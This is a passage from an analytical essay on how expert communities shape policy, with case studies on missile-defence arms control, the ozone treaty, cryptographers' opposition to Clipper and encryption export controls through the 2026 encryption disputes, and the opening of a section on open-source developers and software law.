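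The treaty lasted 30 years, through President Reagan's 1983 plan for a defence in space and the collapse of the Soviet Union. But by the late 1990s American politicians were worried that North Korea and Iran might acquire a few missiles, a threat the theory had not been designed for. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for a bill to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. A group of House members sued to stop him and lost. On 14 June Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have cut both sides' offensive weapons.

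Russia responded roughly as the arms controllers would have predicted, but by then the officials who decided to leave the treaty did not share their view of the problem. The treaty had created a joint commission to handle compliance disputes, but it did not require a president to consult scientists, or even the Senate, before withdrawing. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, reports that many joint programmes supported by the same expert network also eventually faltered, and that observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

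### Atmospheric scientists and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They react with almost nothing, which makes them safe to handle and very long-lived. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more cancer.

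The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But other uses grew, and by 1984 production was higher than before the ban. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut production. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey published evidence of a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century.

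Haas's own case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gives a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers a primary role in the treaty limiting CFCs. They gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both design their policies. They influenced the treaty mainly through the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs.

But counting policymakers as members of the community makes it harder to judge the scientists' influence. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the membership according to Haas, lists Rowland, Molina and other scientists alongside two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. *La communauté épistémique pour la protection de la couche d'ozone*, a French version, also shows Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Benedick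 was the chief American negotiator, so if he was a member, the claim that the community influenced the American position is partly true by definition. The important question is how scientists persuaded people like Benedick and Thomas. Benedick credited the science, subtitling his 2005 Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, "Science Serving Public Policy".

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators did not take the hole into account. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter on what followed, describes major changes in scientific understanding after 1987. Aircraft measurements soon confirmed that chlorine was destroying the Antarctic ozone, and a review led by NASA, the US space agency, reported losses over the northern hemisphere in March 1988. DuPont announced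 that month that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would phase them out completely by 2000. The 1987 decision therefore rested on a well-supported theory and incomplete measurements, the conditions under which Haas expected experts to matter most.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to cooperate. An environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act, which made American regulation likely, and American producers preferred rules that bound their foreign competitors too. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies were central because the problem lent itself to a technological solution and governments needed them to develop substitutes. The scientists' influence best explains why anyone wanted substitutes, but the companies' technology does more to explain how quickly governments could tighten the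 treaty.

The Montreal Protocol, which is still in force, also gave scientists a lasting role that the ABM Treaty had not. Governments must reassess its controls at least every four years, based on expert panels' assessments of the latest science.

### When experts are persuasive

Cross summarized earlier research in a table of conditions under which officials are more likely to listen to an epistemic community. The main conditions can be checked against the two treaties.

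| Condition | Missile defence | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are uncertain because the issue is new, complex or in crisis | Yes: nobody had experience of a nuclear exchange | Yes: nobody knew how much ozone would disappear |
| The experts have access to top decision-makers | Yes, after 1961 | Yes, through the State Department and the EPA |
| They act early, while the terms of the debate are open | Yes: the theory came years before the talks | Yes: the warning came 11 years before the first treaty |
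| Their rivals are divided or unsure of their aims | No: half the Senate backed missile defence in 1969 | Partly: American producers accepted international limits in 1986 |
| The evidence is measurable, and preferably about nature | Only in part: engineers could test interceptors but not Soviet reactions | Yes: ozone levels and reaction rates |
| The aim fits existing norms | No: governments are supposed to defend their people | Partly: some countries had already banned spray cans |

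The arms controllers got their treaty without three of the six conditions on Cross's list, so not all six are necessary. The missing conditions may help explain why the treaty did not last, since supporters of missile defence remained strong and could always argue that a government ought to protect its citizens. Belfield later used the list to assess the influence of AI researchers.

The conditions also come from separate studies of different policies, and some researchers chose cases where experts were likely to have influence. Anthony Zito, whose summary Cross adapted, deliberately chose European policy on acid rain as an easy test. He concluded that experts have the most influence before the costs of change are known, when existing policy is unclear and a crisis has just created new uncertainty.

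Cross doubts that uncertainty matters as much as this research suggests, because it is nearly constant in international affairs and so cannot explain why officials listen to experts on some occasions and not others. She argues that experts are always at work, and that a group may need to establish itself before a crisis to be heard during one. This fits Kingdon's point that solutions have to exist before a policy window opens.

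She hypothesizes that cohesion matters more. When members of a group all give the same advice, they appear to have reached a reasoned consensus, and members who trust one another can settle their differences before they talk to officials. She thinks cohesion depends on professionalism, which she breaks down into selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture. For example, when senior military officers from European Union countries receive rigid instructions that would break an existing consensus, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

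This is a hypothesis, and Adler's factions don't fit it well. They disagreed about a lot and still got a treaty, perhaps because they only needed to agree on why missile defences should be limited. Cross's officers also took part in policymaking already, and cohesion may help people who meet in the same committee every month more than it helps outsiders trying to gain access. Cohesion also doesn't guarantee good advice, since members of a close group may be slow to tell one another they are wrong.

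### Objections to the theory

Several critics think that Haas and his followers overstate experts' influence. David Toke objected that researchers take experts' access to policymakers for granted, and that governments may know more than outside experts about getting through a crisis. Ronald Krebs accepted that experts might dominate technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, but doubted that leaders learn about the basic issues of international politics from them. Cross, who reports both arguments, replies that many epistemic communities have direct access because they are part of government or governments bring them together. That is a good answer for central bankers and military officers, but outsiders still have to gain access.

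Krebs also suspected that experts might be pursuing their own careers or reflecting their national culture. There is some evidence for the second suspicion. Dunlop describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, published in 2007, which found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their position on the political left or right, despite their shared knowledge. An official who hears unanimous advice should therefore check whether the experts also share the same politics.

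Sebenius (1992) argues in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* that an epistemic community begins as a "natural coalition" of people who already believe in its project, and wins by bargaining for enough allies to form a "winning coalition". If he is right, what looks like persuasion may be deal-making. The ozone talks involved a lot of bargaining. In the mid-1980s the United States and its allies, which had already restricted spray cans, wanted everyone to do the same, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which suited producers with spare capacity. The Americans later asked for a cut of about 95 per cent and the Europeans preferred a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut, a figure reached by negotiation rather than scientific calculation.

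Even so, governments would not have been bargaining over CFCs without Molina and Rowland's theory. The science put the question on the agenda and helped negotiators identify which chemicals to discuss, while bargaining settled how much each country gave up. Haas's theory explains how the agenda was set better than it explains what each country conceded. Dunlop makes a related suggestion, that researchers should judge epistemic communities by what officials learn from them, since their effect on the final policy is usually indirect.

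Dunlop also argues that Haas's cases are extreme ones that show the most influence experts can have. Haas's major study was of pollution in the Mediterranean, where scientists persuaded governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have chosen. A reader who knows only such cases will expect too much of experts. Looser use of the term "epistemic community" has also made failures harder to count. Dunlop found 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's essay, but few of their authors had identified a community by checking for the four shared beliefs. Most used the term for any group of experts who gave advice.

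Haas anticipated some of this. Contributors to his 1992 volume compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. One of them, John Ikenberry, found that British and American economists planning the postwar economy could agree only on matters removed from everyday politics.

Later researchers have found cases in which experts competed and officials chose among them. In her study of growth hormones for cattle, Dunlop found that American and European communities interpreted the same evidence differently, and that each side's advice helped justify a different policy. In South Africa, the political scientist Jeremy Youde described a "counter-epistemic community" that offered a rival account of AIDS. President Thabo Mbeki took its members seriously, and his government delayed giving patients antiretroviral drugs for years, although the great majority of AIDS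 researchers supported their use.

Climate change is the most important test of whether the ozone case generalises. Many of the campaigners and diplomats who had worked on the Montreal Protocol expected to repeat their success. Climate scientists had measurable evidence, a broad consensus and, from 1988, an international panel that reported regularly to governments. But the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 achieved far less. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements, whereas cutting carbon emissions threatened whole industries and could raise energy prices for everyone.

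## Technical proof: cryptographers against the Clipper chip and export controls

Cryptographers, who design and break codes, can sometimes challenge a policy more directly than the atmospheric scientists who measured the damage from CFCs, because they can make the system a government proposes fail. Opponents can test such a demonstration for themselves, and it bears directly on the policy. American cryptographers produced two well-known demonstrations in the 1990s, one against a government plan for wiretapping encrypted communications and one against the official encryption standard. By 2000 the government had dropped the plan and most of its limits on exporting encryption. It is harder to say how much of this the demonstrations caused, because software companies wanted the same outcome.

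### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Until the 1970s nearly all serious American work on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. University researchers then began to publish strong methods of their own. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), an appendix to the Academy report on secrecy, describes the quarrels that followed. In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to a professional society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its next symposium might break the arms export law. He gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The society went ahead, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression,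 and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

The threat was plausible. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the export rules covered technical data as well as goods, so a talk at an open meeting inside the United States could count as an export if foreigners might hear it. The Patent Office could also impose secrecy on inventors. When George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the office ordered him to keep it secret, under threat of two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

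According to The Encryption Compendium, an online guide to writing on encryption, the NSA asked Congress for a law limiting publication, did not get one, and turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

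The group recommended a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could, and authors who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

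By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. Wallerstein suggests this was manageable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get past it. A later law article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the system had failed and called for legislation. The researchers had conceded little, because they kept the final decision about what to publish. When the government next proposed an encryption policy, an open field of experts outside the NSA could examine it.

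### How the Clipper chip worked

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the receiver needs to unscramble it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA quickly drew up an alternative and AT&T agreed to build that instead. The White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993 as "a voluntary program" (quoted in a 1994 report by USACM, the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery).

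The alternative was Clipper, a tamper-resistant microchip that used key escrow, in which someone other than the users keeps a copy of the key. Clipper encrypted data with Skipjack, a secret NSA method with 80-bit keys (strings of 80 ones and zeros). These were far stronger than the 56-bit keys of the official Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Each chip left the factory with its own permanent key, the unit key. The government kept it in two halves, held by two different agencies, which could recover it only by combining them. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key that scrambled the conversation. The chip also transmitted a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained three things:

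- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number calculated from the other data so that a receiver could detect errors or tampering (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole package again with a "family key" common to all such chips. Police with a lawful wiretap would record the call and the field, then decrypt the field with the family key to read the serial number. They would take that number and their authorisation to the two agencies, combine the halves of the unit key, and use it to decrypt the session key and then the call. To stop people from leaving out the field, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

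Cryptographers objected at once. They asked why criminals would buy a product that the government had announced it could read, who would protect the database of keys from thieves, and why anyone should trust a secret algorithm. To address the last question, officials let five civilian experts examine the algorithm, Skipjack, and in July 1993 the five reported finding no significant weakness. One of them, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, went on to defend Clipper in public, but most of the profession was hostile. The government's standards institute received 320 comments on the draft standard, only two of them favourable, and adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

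### Blaze's attack

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, which was making the first Clipper telephone. In his memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze recalls learning of the scheme from the *New York Times*. When NSA staff visited the laboratory to answer questions, he and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked to post a summary on the internet, and the visitors agreed. The summary avoided polemic, and a week later the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters. He came home with samples of a new plug-in computer card that used the same escrow system to protect email and files, and the agency agreed that he could publish what he found.

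Blaze asked what would stop someone from using the card's strong encryption without giving the police a usable access field, a question he could answer by testing the card. Most other critics were arguing about whether to trust the government, or about a secret method they could not inspect.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, worked this out through the card's ordinary interface, without opening the hardware. A receiving chip does not know the sender's unit key, so it can check only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key in the field is genuine. When Blaze tried a field from an earlier session, and then a genuine one with a single bit changed, the card rejected both. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so any random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. The sender can test guesses on his own card without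 sending them to the receiver.

Each test took about 38 milliseconds, and finding a string that passed took 65,536 attempts on average:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The work of forging the field divides almost perfectly among several cards, so 60 cards would need less than 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message as usual. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

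If both parties were willing to cheat, the sender could leave out the field, and the receiver's card could generate a valid one and feed it back to itself. This was easier than forging the field, but forgery was more dangerous to the scheme because it also worked when the receiver followed the rules.

Blaze acknowledged the limits of his attack. A delay of 42 minutes hardly matters for a stored file, as he showed with a working file-encryption program, but nobody would wait that long to start a telephone call. Telephone calls were Clipper's main purpose and probably the richest source of wiretap evidence. The attack also didn't expose anyone's messages. A checksum of 32 or 64 bits would repair the design by making guessing hopeless, though the longer field would mean re-engineering many components. Simpler repairs had drawbacks too. If a card shut down after too many bad fields, for example,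 a vandal could disable it by adding noise to the line.

The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page on 2 June 1994. Some AT&T executives could not understand why their own laboratory would publish the finding, but the laboratory's managers defended Blaze. *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) maintained that the government had met its basic design objective and that key escrow was still the only technology of its kind. That was a fair answer for telephones. But officials had presented the scheme as a reliable balance between privacy and policing, and Blaze had defeated part of it with one of the NSA's own cards.

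Blaze needed access as well as skill. The NSA lent him the hardware and his managers protected him, and without both he might have had nothing to publish. Frankel and Yung extended the work in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, which reported attacks on Clipper and several rival escrow designs.

### Export controls, PGP and the courts

The US government's main leverage over encryption was an export rule. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, though anyone could make and sell it at home. For most of the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with keys no longer than about 40 bits. Since few companies wanted to maintain two versions of a product, the rule also weakened the encryption in products sold to Americans.

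Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, made export controls on encryption hard to enforce. In June 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption for email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict books.

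The engineer Phil Karn exposed the same inconsistency in 1994, when the State Department told him that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. Karn sued, and a federal judge dismissed his case in 1996.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption system. The government allowed people to export hash functions but not encryption systems, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish the program. In 1995 he sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group founded in 1990. His lawyers argued that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996 that source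 code is speech, and later that year held that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. In May 1999 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold her similar ruling on the rules that replaced it.

The case did not settle that code is speech, though people often cite it as if it did. In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew its opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed its rules before that hearing, so the larger panel never ruled. But in April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

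Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, the Academy's working arm, to study encryption policy. The committee of 16 included Martin Hellman, one of the founders of public academic cryptography, and Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA. Officials had long implied that critics would change their minds if they could see the secret evidence, a kind of boundary work that no outsider could answer. Thirteen members obtained security clearances and heard the classified briefings. In May 1996 the council concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without secret information, and that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. It recommended that no law restrict domestic encryption and that the government relax export controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit DES products easy to export. It also advised officials not to promote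 escrow aggressively before anyone had much experience with it.

The administration took only part of the advice. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a newer name for escrow.

### The DES cracker

A 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. Cryptographers had argued since the 1970s that a determined opponent could build a machine to try them all, while officials kept telling Congress that this was impractical. In July 1998 the EFF unveiled such a machine. The cryptographer Paul Kocher led its design, and the project cost less than $250,000. Its 1,856 custom chips tried about 90 billion keys a second, enough to search every key in a little over nine days and to find the right one in half that time on average. It found the key in a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours, after searching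 about a quarter of the possibilities.

The EFF published the chip designs and software for its DES-cracking machine as a printed book, so that readers abroad could scan the pages and build their own. Critics of DES had been estimating the cost of such a machine for two decades, but officials could dispute their assumptions until the EFF built one at a known price. The demonstration also made the National Research Council's compromise outdated, since 56-bit keys no longer looked safe.

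In September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports. A year later it announced a much larger change, which took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, though not to embargoed countries. Programmers could post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government where it was.

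### Four groups with different jobs

Writers often call all these opponents "the cryptographers". There were at least four groups, and they did different things.

| Group | What it contributed | Where it had effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cypherpunks | Free software and public code-breaking challenges | The internet, beyond the reach of licensing |
| Academic and industrial researchers | Attacks, published analyses and expert testimony | Conferences, committees, the press |
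| Civil liberties groups | Lawsuits, the DES machine and negotiation | Courts and Congress |
| Software firms | Lobbying, and evidence of lost sales | Congress and the Commerce Department |

The cypherpunks, who formed around a mailing list begun in 1992, wanted to protect privacy by writing software instead of petitioning for laws. They had few allies in Washington, and many of them distrusted bargaining there. In 1995 one of them, Hal Finney, posted a message encrypted with the 40-bit version of Netscape's web browser, the version Netscape could legally export. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, decrypted it in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

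The groups also shared members. John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems, helped found both the cypherpunks and the EFF. He was also one of 11 specialists, including Blaze, Bellovin and Hellman's collaborator Whitfield Diffie, who wrote a 1997 report on the risks of key recovery. They argued that any key recovery system would be more expensive, more complicated and less secure than one without it, because it adds a secret way in and people who can misuse it. This general argument mattered because the government kept replacing its designs, so an attack on one of them could not settle the question.

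### CALEA, the loss of 1994

Four months after Blaze made the front page, the same movement lost a different argument about wiretaps. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had complained since 1992 that digital telephone networks were becoming hard to tap, and it wanted a law requiring companies to build in access. Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994, in the last days of its session and without a recorded vote in either chamber. The Act required telephone carriers to design their networks so that police with legal authority could intercept calls, and it authorised $500 million to help the carriers pay for this.

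The EFF had helped to negotiate the Act. Jerry Berman, who ran the organisation from Washington, believed that Congress would pass some version of the bill and that improving it was better than opposing it. He worked with Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, and they won concessions. The Act exempted "information services", which covered the internet. It did not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier had supplied the encryption and held the key. It also strengthened the legal protection of email records.

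Other privacy groups campaigned against the bill, and many of the EFF's own supporters felt betrayed. Berman left at the end of 1994 and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology, and several colleagues went with him. The EFF moved to San Francisco the following year and put more of its effort into lawsuits such as Bernstein's.

Nobody can know whether refusal would have worked better. Berman's critics could point out that the session was almost over and that an organised fight might have delayed the bill until it ended. But the FBI's director had lobbied hard, the telephone companies had settled for money, and a new Congress might have passed the original, broader bill. The encryption clause was valuable because it kept the FBI from using CALEA to ban strong encryption while the export fight was at its height.

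The internet exemption was less durable. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and many internet telephone services, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2006. Opponents had also warned that built-in access would attract spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied some information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

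CALEA differed from Clipper in ways that help explain their different outcomes. Clipper was voluntary, so customers could defeat it by not buying it, but carriers had to obey CALEA. A few regulated companies ran the networks, and the government offered to pay them to comply. In 1994 no one had a technical demonstration to offer against CALEA, because the FBI was asking for a general capability and there was no device to test.

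### Why the government gave way

Clipper's failure can be explained mostly without Blaze's paper. AT&T was the only company that made a full product around the system, its telephones cost more than $1,000 each, and the government had to promise to buy a large number. Clipper required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a product that let American agencies decrypt their communications. Blaze thinks his result may have hastened the end, but that escrow would have failed anyway because of the cost and the danger of keeping a growing database of keys.

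The timing supports Blaze's modesty about his influence. In July 1994, seven weeks after the front-page story, Vice President Al Gore wrote that the administration would consider other kinds of escrow for computer networks. But his letter was to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress whose district included Microsoft, who dropped a proposal to ease export controls on software in return. She had begun her campaign in 1993, before Blaze examined any card.

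The government did not then make escrow compulsory, and weak sales cannot explain why. In 1997 the FBI asked Congress to require escrow, and the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required access to encrypted messages inside the United States. Another House committee rejected a similar amendment that September. Software firms and civil liberties groups lobbied against the amendment together, and they could cite the cryptographers' report from that May. The technical community probably mattered more here than in Clipper's collapse, because its arguments gave members of Congress a reason to vote against the FBI besides companies' profits.

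Commercial pressure is the best single explanation for the relaxation of export controls. Companies told Congress that they were losing business to foreign rivals, and by 1999 a majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to lift most controls. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Controls that reduced American firms' sales without keeping encryption from foreigners were hard to defend. But foreign products had existed for years, and the NSA still valued the controls because they kept weak encryption in the most widely used American software. The availability of foreign products made the policy look futile, and companies' lobbying made supporting the controls politically risky.

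The DES machine had less effect than its fame suggests. The government freed 56-bit products from export controls in September 1998, two months after the EFF's demonstration, but the two-year arrangement for those products was about to expire anyway. The government also freed only the key length that the EFF had just shown to be weak, whereas an administration acting on the demonstration would have chosen a longer one. The machine more likely made the 56-bit limit impossible to hold for long.

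The government's risk of losing in court explains the source-code provision of the 2000 rules better than it explains the rest. Companies selling finished software needed only permission to export their products, but Bernstein was demanding a right for anyone to publish source code, and the larger appeals panel was about to hear his case. If the government had lost, a court might have struck down much more of the licensing system. Companies that used open-source software also wanted the change, so the lawsuit was not the only cause, but without it the provision would probably have been narrower or later.

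Cryptographers discredited particular designs, supplied arguments that others used in Congress and court, and wrote the free software that made export controls look pointless. Most of the political pressure, however, came from an industry whose interests happened to match theirs. The evidence therefore does not show that the government yielded because cryptographers proved it wrong.

### The dispute since 2015

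Outsiders who block a government demand may have to keep defending that result for decades. Blaze noted in 2011 that the police's worst fears had not come true. Of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest annual report, police had encountered encryption in six, and it had not stopped any of them. Then Apple and Google began to encrypt the contents of phones by default, and messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and receiver hold the keys. The FBI warned that it was "going dark", and its director, James Comey, asked companies to find a way to give it access.

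In July 2015, 15 specialists, many of them from the group that had written the 1997 report, answered with *Keys Under Doormats*. Their first main objection was that guaranteed access would reverse the practice of discarding each session key after use, which keeps a later theft from exposing old messages. The second was that access would make systems more complicated and so more prone to flaws. The third was that whoever held the access keys would become a target for every hostile government. They also asked which countries would be entitled to access, since a company that granted it to the US government would find it hard to refuse China's.

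Unlike Blaze, the specialists had no device to break. Comey had left companies to invent a design, so they could only describe the general risks and list questions that a real proposal would have to answer. That is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because an official can reply that cleverer engineers will find a solution. Still, in October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek legislation for the time being. A few months later the Justice Department tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead terrorist's phone, but it dropped the case in March 2016 when an outside party got into the phone.

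Britain has gone further with its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which allows ministers to serve a company with a secret "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to hand over data. One notice to Apple targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys to iCloud backups only on users' own devices. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. The notice also covered American customers, and the Home Office dropped it under pressure from Washington, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. The Home Office then issued a new notice for British users only, which Apple challenged in July 2026 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. Privacy International, Liberty and others had brought their own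 complaint in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, after almost two years of ministers refusing to confirm or deny it. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and will hold a hearing in the first half of 2027. Secrecy hinders a technical community, since nobody can test, or even criticise in detail, an order the government will not acknowledge. The only concession so far came from American political pressure, and British users still do not have the feature.

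In that case, a government spokesperson replied that elected governments and independent judges, not companies, should make decisions about public safety. Cryptographers cannot answer that argument with mathematics. They can estimate how much weaker a system becomes if police can enter it, but how much weakness is worth accepting to catch more child abusers is a question about values, on which they have no special authority.

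In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original draft included client-side scanning, in which software on a user's device checks messages before they are encrypted. Cryptographers opposed it, and a group of them had argued in 2021 that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages, and the member states did the same after years of negotiation (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

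Voluntary scanning by companies remains in dispute. A temporary regulation adopted in July 2026 allows it until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions in late November. At least nine governments wanted a permanent law letting companies search for known images, new images and attempts by adults to groom children. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and particular users, with approval in advance. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that courts would strike down any text that permitted mass surveillance, so the fear of losing in court is again part of the negotiations.

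The protection for encryption may not survive the last round of negotiations. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the German Bar Association warned that Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association fears that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices. Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter opposing them. On 2 December 2026 the negotiators had not agreed on the main points, and they were due to meet again on 8 December.

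## Power to block: open-source developers and software law

Cryptographers got much of their political strength from software companies that happened to want the same thing. Open-source developers are more closely tied to business and government, because both depend on their code. A program is open source if anyone may read, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. Volunteers started many of these programs, though companies now pay a large share of the people who work on them.

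The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) reports that Synopsys, a company that sells software audits, found open-source code in 96 per cent of the code bases it reviewed, and in all of those from aerospace, aviation, car-making and transport. The code bases were not a random sample, but industry does depend on open-source code. In December 2021 a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, a free tool that a handful of volunteers maintained and a vast number of products used to record their own activity. A month later the White House held a meeting on open-source security and invited the Apache Software Foundation, the charity behind Log4j, along with Google and Microsoft.

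Open-source developers cannot strike by withdrawing code that others depend on. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu, angry about a dispute over a name, deleted his work from npm, a service that distributes JavaScript code. One of the deleted programs, left-pad, was only 11 lines long, but software around the world failed to build without it. npm put it back about two hours later, as its licence allowed. Since developers cannot take back code they have released, their leverage is mostly indirect. Companies that build on open code have a reason to oppose laws that would make it illegal or expensive to write.

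### How programmers learned the law

Open-source developers deal with the law every time they release a program. In 1984 the programmer Richard Stallman began writing a free operating system, and he later wrote the GNU General Public License to protect it. Under this licence the author keeps the copyright and lets anyone copy and change the program, provided that those who distribute changed versions use the same terms and supply the source code. Stallman thus used copyright, which normally restricts copying, to keep programs free to copy and change.

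In *Coding Freedom*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system assembled by volunteers. Debian tested applicants on its licensing principles as well as their technical skill, so its members learned to argue about copyright much as they argued about bugs. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, this relationship to the law gives free software hackers their distinct identity.

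Developers also came to believe that code is speech, the argument Bernstein's lawyers had used against the export rules. It suited them because it relied on a freedom most Americans already supported and required no agreement about anything else. Tushnet (2013), reviewing the book in *reading list*, describes a very limited politics that is effective because it stays separate from other kinds. Libertarians and socialists could work on the same program and defend the same licence. But such a movement had few allies outside computing when it needed votes.

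### DeCSS and the copyright act

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998 with almost no opposition, after the Senate had approved its version 99 to 0. The Act banned tools for getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works, even if the user had bought the work. Film studios and record companies wanted the ban. Telephone and internet companies might have resisted, but they obtained protection from liability for their customers' copying. Librarians and some electronics manufacturers objected, but open-source developers had hardly begun to organise.

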